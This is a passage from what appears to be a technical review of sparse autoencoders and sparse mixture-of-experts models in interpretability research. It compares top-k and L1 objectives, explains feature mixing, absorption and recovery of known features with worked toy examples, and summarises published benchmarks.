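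They then designed MoE-X, a mixture-of-experts model with sparse activity inside each expert. Its experts use ReLU, and its router estimates how many neurons each expert would activate and picks the experts with the fewest. *Coverage* in the table is the F1 score of the best neuron for each board feature, averaged over features. *Reconstruction* measures how well the whole board can be recovered from the neurons.

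| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (GPT-2 design) | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, better version | 0.312 | 0.528 |

All four had similar losses. The models were matched by active parameters, so the standard mixture and MoE-X had four times as many neurons in total as the dense model. This can raise their coverage, which is again computed from the best neurons. With the same number of neurons as the standard mixture, MoE-X barely improved coverage but clearly improved reconstruction. Nearly all of that gain came from ReLU, which cut active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. With ReLU and an ordinary router, reconstruction was already 0.829. Selecting a few experts is evidently not enough to make the neurons inside them sparse.

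Monet scored below even the dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that the shared parts prevent its experts from working independently. But their test measured neurons, and the claim about Monet concerns its experts, so the poor score doesn't rule out monosemantic routing. On ordinary text, automated descriptions of neurons in the small MoE-X model were about as accurate as those of sparse autoencoder latents from GPT-2, and descriptions of neurons in a larger MoE-X model were more accurate.

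## Top-k and L1 sparse autoencoders compared

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on similar activations using either a top-k rule or an L1 penalty. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of a hard limit on active units from the effect of sparsity in general.

### Objectives and shrinkage

Let x be the vector that the SAE has to copy and aᵢ the activation of latent i. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the latents' output directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a fixed bias. An L1 SAE minimises

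‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The output directions usually have a length of 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the activations and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without silencing any latents. A top-k SAE minimises only the first term, ‖x − x̂‖². In practice, both types often need an extra loss term to revive dead latents.

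The L1 penalty shrinks activations. Suppose an input contains one feature of strength 3, and one latent's direction matches it exactly. If the latent's activation is a and the penalty's weight is λ, the loss is (3 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the latent activates at 2.5 instead of 3. Every active latent loses the same 0.5, and a feature weaker than 0.5 gets an activation of zero. The following table applies this to an input with three perpendicular features.

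| SAE | Strong feature | Medium feature | Weak feature | Active latents | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | – | – |
| L1, λ = 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.16 |
| L1, λ = 0.46 | 2.77 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 3 | 0.16 |

With two active latents each, the top-k SAE has about a quarter of the L1 SAE's error. The L1 SAE matches top-k's reconstruction only when it has three active latents. The latents have the same directions in every row, so neither SAE is more monosemantic. Top-k only removes the shrinkage here, and adding 0.5 to each active latent of the first L1 SAE would do the same.

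The hard limit causes a problem when the number of features varies between inputs. Suppose k = 2, and two inputs produce the activations (3, 0.1, 0) and (2.5, 2, 1). Top-k keeps the 0.1, which may be noise, and drops the 1. *BatchTopK*, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda proposed in 2024, instead keeps the b × k largest activations across a batch of b inputs. Here it would keep 3, 2.5, 2 and 1, so the first input would have one active latent and the second would have three.

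*JumpReLU* leaves a latent's activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold τ and sets it to zero otherwise. It doesn't shrink activations or fix the number of active latents, but training needs a separate sparsity loss. After training, researchers convert a BatchTopK SAE into a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents, so that its output for one input doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. The latents then no longer compete directly. Evidence from BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs therefore bears less directly on a layer that selects k winners for every input.

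### Better reconstruction and better latents

Makhzani and Frey introduced the top-k autoencoder in 2013 and judged its features mainly by how well a classifier performed with them. Bricken and colleagues used an L1 penalty when they applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a language model in 2023. In 2024, Gao and colleagues used top-k again in their SAEs on GPT-4 and found that it gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than L1.

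They also tried to measure the quality of the latents directly, by checking whether single latents matched features for which they had labelled data, whether simple explanations predicted when a latent was active, and whether removing a latent had only a few effects on the model's predictions. These measures generally improved as the SAEs grew, which is evidence for the benefits of width at least as much as for those of the top-k rule.

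*SAEBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and others, compares types of SAE on a broader set of tests, including sparse probing and automated interpretation. Its main finding was that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on the other tests. The example above gives one reason to expect this.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether SAE latents distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. They point out that squared error and the number of active latents do not show whether an SAE captures meaning. Ordinary ReLU SAEs remained competitive with top-k and JumpReLU SAEs on this test, according to the summary by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*.

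The tests of monosemanticity may be unreliable. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* derives conditions that any valid measure of polysemanticity should satisfy when the true features are unknown, and applies them to open-source SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. No widely used measure clearly passed. Automated interpretation, one of the most expensive, did worse than much simpler measures. So the evidence that top-k latents are more monosemantic than L1 latents is much weaker than the evidence that they reconstruct better.

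### How a small k mixes features

A hard limit can also make latents less monosemantic. This calculation is a simplified illustration, not a published result. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. Each occurs alone in 10% of inputs, and they occur together in 5%, about twice as often as they would by chance. The SAE has two latents and k = 1. If each latent matches one feature exactly, the SAE reconstructs single-feature inputs perfectly. When both features are present, it has to drop one, which gives an error of 1. The average loss is therefore 0.05.

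Now turn B's latent toward A by an angle θ. This latent wins whenever both features are present, because its direction now covers part of each. The error is sin²θ on inputs with B alone and 1 − sin 2θ on inputs with both, so the average loss is

0.10 sin²θ + 0.05 (1 − sin 2θ).

For a small angle θ, the loss rises by about 0.10 θ² on inputs with B alone and falls by about 0.10 θ on inputs with both. The decrease is larger, so a slight turn always lowers the total loss. The best angle is 22.5 degrees, where the loss is 0.029. The latent's output direction then has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with B and 0.38 with A.

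With k = 2, the SAE could represent both features, and there would be no reason to rotate either latent's direction. A third latent for the combination "A and B" would also remove the error, but the number of such combinations becomes impractical when there are many features. Inputs here have only 0.3 features on average, well below k, but the 5% with more than k features cause the mixing. BatchTopK could avoid this by activating two latents for those inputs.

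Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated this kind of mixing in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), using SAEs trained on synthetic data. They varied L0, the average number of active latents, mostly using BatchTopK. In the smallest test, five perpendicular features each occurred in 40% of inputs, so two were present on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features perfectly. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved the SAE away from the correct solution it had started from, and the latents for the other four features each acquired a positive component of the feature correlated with them.

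When the correlation was negative, the four latents acquired a negative component instead. The fixed bias in the reconstruction probably explains this. The bias can supply an average amount of a feature that the SAE often drops, and a latent for a feature that rarely occurs with the dropped feature can then subtract the excess. Most features in language rarely occur together, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect this to be common. For example, a latent for French poetry would contain a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

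They then used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 present on average.

| L0 | Latents after training |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent affected by mixing, especially those for common features |
| 11 | All features correct |
| 18 | Some latents mixed, many still correct |

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Comparing the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore select the wrong SAE. The true features were perpendicular and each could have its own latent, so neither overlapping directions nor too few latents explains why the trained SAE failed to learn them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct latents are not a local minimum of the loss when L0 is too low.

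The starting value of L0 also mattered. The SAE still learned the correct features when L0 fell from 20 to the correct value of 11. When L0 rose from 2 to 11, many latents remained wrong, even after the last 5,000 training steps at 11. This is another reason to start with a large k and lower it, as Makhzani and Frey did to prevent dead units.

In a real model nobody knows the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it by finding the L0 with the lowest average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of output directions, because latents that contain parts of the same features should resemble one another. In the synthetic tests, this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2b, the L0 chosen this way matched the one with the best sparse-probing results, and they conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. The idea of a single correct value is less clear in a language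 model, though, because the number of features present depends on how finely we divide them.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* expresses the cost of avoiding mixtures as a simple sum. It assumes perpendicular features of equal strength and latents that either contain a feature fully or not at all. For a monosemantic SAE under these assumptions,

average squared error + average number of active latents = average number of features present.

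If inputs contain three features on average and two latents are active, the error is 1. Whenever the best SAE for a given k is polysemantic, a monosemantic one can match its error only by activating more than k latents on average. The number of extra latents depends on how often features occur together, and for some data it is zero. In one small demonstration, an SAE with k = 2 had three latents to represent four features. It started out nearly monosemantic, but its latents rotated toward mixtures of features as its error fell. Unlike the SAEs in *Sparse but Wrong*, this one was also too narrow.

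### Surplus places, absorption and dense latents

A k that is too large causes different problems. Suppose features A and B occur one at a time, and k = 2. Two latents that match the features exactly give zero error. Two latents that each lean 10 degrees away from the other feature also give zero error, because the SAE can reconstruct A by activating the first at 1.05 and the second at 0.18. Both pairs stay within the limit of two active latents, so the top-k loss is the same for both.

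An L1 penalty favors the correct code, because the activations add up to 1 in that code and 1.23 in the tilted one. L1 therefore has an advantage when inputs contain fewer features than k allows, as the earlier comparison in toy networks suggested.

But L1 can also favour mixtures. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and others) describes *feature absorption*, in which a latent for a specific feature takes over part of the role of a general one. For example, the word "snake" starts with S, so an SAE could activate one latent for "starts with S" and another for "snake". If the two features have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1, the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same input with an activation of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The general latent then does not activate on "snake", although it does on other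 words that start with S.

Under top-k, absorption frees one of the k places, which lowers the loss only if it is needed for another feature. Either way, a researcher looking at the inputs that activate the "starts with S" latent would see nothing wrong, because they all start with S. The fault is that the latent fails to activate on some other words that start with S, which a probe for such words would detect as low recall.

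Some latents are active on a large share of all tokens. In a top-k SAE, each one takes up one of the k places whenever it is active, so if k = 32 and five latents are nearly always active, usually only 27 places remain for the others. These dense latents often look uninterpretable, but Sun, Stolfo and others argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) that they represent real properties of the model's activations. If so, forcing every latent to activate rarely would split up these properties or lose them.

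### Sparser latents and cleaner concepts

Greater sparsity usually improves monosemanticity scores. In vision-language models, Pach and colleagues found that a smaller k gave latents with more coherent images but made reconstruction worse. They also tested an SAE with no more latents than the original layer had neurons. When they ranked the latents and neurons by score, about 90% of the latents did better than the neurons, a gain that extra width can't explain.

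Fereidouni and colleagues measured how well a latent's activation strength separates labelled concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The score usually rose as fewer latents were active, but on a dataset of film reviews it fell by 18% when the number of active latents dropped from 116 to 55. On another review dataset, it fell by 11.5% between 48 and 15 active latents. The score tends to be higher for rarely active latents, which makes these falls more surprising. Wider SAEs also scored lower in some cases. On the film reviews, the score was 0.183 for the original neurons, 0.386 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.219 for one with about 65,000.

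These SAEs come from the Gemma Scope collection and use JumpReLU, so the results concern sparsity in general, not top-k competition. Each dataset also has only two labels, positive and negative. A sparser SAE might replace one latent for praise with separate latents for praise of acting, music or plot, which could raise or lower the average score without making any latent polysemantic.

Sparsity also affects whether an SAE represents a concept with one latent or a combination. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares single latents with combinations in ReLU and top-k SAEs trained on image and text embeddings. The concepts are image classes, such as tench (a fish), and the star ratings of reviews. The paper starts with one latent, then requires several to be active together.

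In very sparse SAEs, adding latents usually lowered the F1 score, because each latent covered a different part of the concept and few examples activated all of them. At intermediate sparsity, F1 rose with the first few latents and then fell. In denser SAEs it rose more slowly, because the latents were broad and often active together, so identifying a concept took many of them. This resembles what we would expect in hidden layers, where a larger k lets features use several units. But an image of a tench has many properties, so a set of latents that identifies it may be a compositional code rather than combinatorial superposition.

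Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards a latent for responding to similar images. They measured class purity, the share of the images activating a latent that belong to its most common class. Purity increased for every combination of image model and SAE type they tried, including top-k and BatchTopK, and in the best case it rose from 0.152 to 0.723. Training for sparsity and reconstruction alone had evidently not made the latents as selective as they could be. But class purity, like the coherence score, is biased against latents for a single property, such as red, so a gain in purity may partly reflect a loss of compositional codes.

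### Recovery of known features

An SAE may fail to recover the true features even with a suitable k. Cui and colleagues illustrate this with three features in two dimensions. The first feature has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. If the features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the opposite pair mostly cancels out and the SAE's input is (0.5, 0.2). Its latents reconstruct this input perfectly with activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which don't match the true strengths.

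The strongest feature now looks weaker than the first one, and the third has vanished. With k = 1, the SAE would select the wrong feature. An L1 penalty doesn't cause this shrinkage, so replacing the penalty with a top-k rule doesn't remove it. Cui and colleagues analyze a simplified SAE with no bias and the same weights for encoding and decoding. They prove that it recovers all features when these are so rare that nearly every input contains at most one. Without that condition, according to their theory, it generally doesn't recover them all.

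Synthetic data allow a direct check of recovery. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a later benchmark by the same two researchers as *Sparse but Wrong*, extends this to larger and more realistic datasets. The Sparse Transformer allows a similar check on features that a network learned from text, because its neurons' output vectors are known.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a top-k SAE to reconstruct the output of the model's middle MLP layer. They compared it with a *transcoder*, which has the same design but predicts the layer's output from its input. Both had 8,192 latents and k = 8, the same as the layer. For each neuron, they found the latent whose output direction had the highest cosine similarity to the neuron's output vector, then averaged these similarities across neurons.

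| Setting | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 4 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| Top-k, k = 8 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| Top-k, k = 16 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, k = 8 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, k = 8 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

(A Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of latents so that the smaller groups can reconstruct the input alone.) The SAE's cosine was 0.465 in the main run, while the table shows averages over three random seeds. At that cosine, the best latent accounts for only about 22% of the squared length of a neuron's output vector, compared with 50% for the transcoder, whose cosine was 0.709. Yet the SAE's squared error was under 4% of the size of the output on the researchers' normalised scale, so good reconstruction didn't reliably indicate whether the SAE had found the neurons.

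Halving k made recovery much worse, as *Sparse but Wrong* would predict. Doubling k made recovery slightly better, which the paper would not predict, though it found that many latents stay correct when k is too high. BatchTopK had no advantage here, perhaps because the layer itself has the same limit of eight for every token.

The conditions seem ideal for an SAE because it had the right number of latents and the right k, and a perfect set of output directions existed. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that learning what a layer does identifies its units better than learning to copy its output.

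Another possible cause is that an SAE has only one step to identify the active neurons. The layer's 8,192 output vectors share 256 dimensions, so they overlap. Suppose the vectors point in random directions, seven neurons are active with a strength of 1, and an eighth has a strength of one third. If the SAE compares the layer's output with every neuron's vector, nearly 200 inactive neurons will typically match it better than the eighth does. A transcoder avoids this problem because it receives the same input as the neurons. The SAE's low score may therefore come partly from its limited encoder, and not only from being trained to copy its input.

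#### Random baselines

In 256 dimensions, the closest of 8,192 random directions has an average cosine similarity of about 0.24 with any given vector. The SAE's score of 0.465 is clearly above this chance level, but it is less impressive than if chance gave zero. If the neurons' vectors are concentrated in fewer dimensions, the chance level is higher.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Korznikov, Galichin and others, compares trained SAEs with versions in which some components, such as the latents' directions, stay random. The random versions came close to the trained ones on the usual SAE tests of automated interpretation, sparse probing and interventions. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that training found the model's own features. These results don't show that all latents are arbitrary, but a claim about top-k latents needs a comparison with a partly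 random SAE of the same k and width.

#### Variation between seeds

In the Sparse Transformer test, average scores varied by about 0.0002 or less across random seeds. But two SAEs can have the same average score while recovering different neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose compared the latents themselves and found that they varied more between seeds in top-k SAEs than in L1 SAEs, even at similar sparsity. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* describes both methods as sensitive to their settings and sometimes inconsistent.

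The greater variation may arise because only winners receive gradients, so small differences at the start can decide which latent takes over a feature. Spare places could also contribute, because they let several sets of latents reconstruct the same input. A latent that appears with one seed but not another may still have a clear meaning, but we can't assume that it corresponds to a single unit of the model's computation.

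### From copying to performing a task

An SAE's squared error depends on how strong a feature is, not on whether the model uses it. Dropping a strong feature raises the error a lot even if the model doesn't use it, while dropping a weak one raises it only a little even if that feature changes the next word. In a hidden layer trained on next-word prediction, the loss depends instead on how much a feature affects the prediction. With a small k, the layer's active units should represent the features that affect the prediction most, and the layer can drop the rest without mixing them into other units. We should therefore expect fewer mixtures in a task-trained layer than in an SAE with the same k and the same input features.

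The argument about two correlated features still applies when the layer needs both. If the top-k limit often excludes A's unit while B's is active, training can lower the loss by adding a little of A's effect to the outgoing weights of B's unit. This lowers the loss less if A's effect can reach the output another way. The Sparse Transformer may be less prone to mixing than the models of Takahashi and colleagues because its residual stream provides other routes, while in their models the hidden state itself must pass through the top-k rule.

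Width helps less than the earlier comparison with one-hot models suggested. In *Sparse but Wrong*, the SAE had a latent for every feature but still mixed features because k was below the number of features present. Widening a hidden layer allows more dedicated units, but it doesn't increase k, the number that can be active together. A task-trained layer also usually has far fewer units per feature than an SAE, so it may have to merge features because it has too few units, as well as mix them because k is too low.

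Researchers could test whether this happens in the 35 models that Korznikov and colleagues released. They could measure how similar the neurons' output vectors are at each k while holding the width constant, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did for SAEs. If mixing is a problem at k = 8, the average similarity should fall as k rises to 16 or 32. Similarity would be an imperfect measure of mixing, because two monosemantic neurons that promote the same words may also have similar output vectors.
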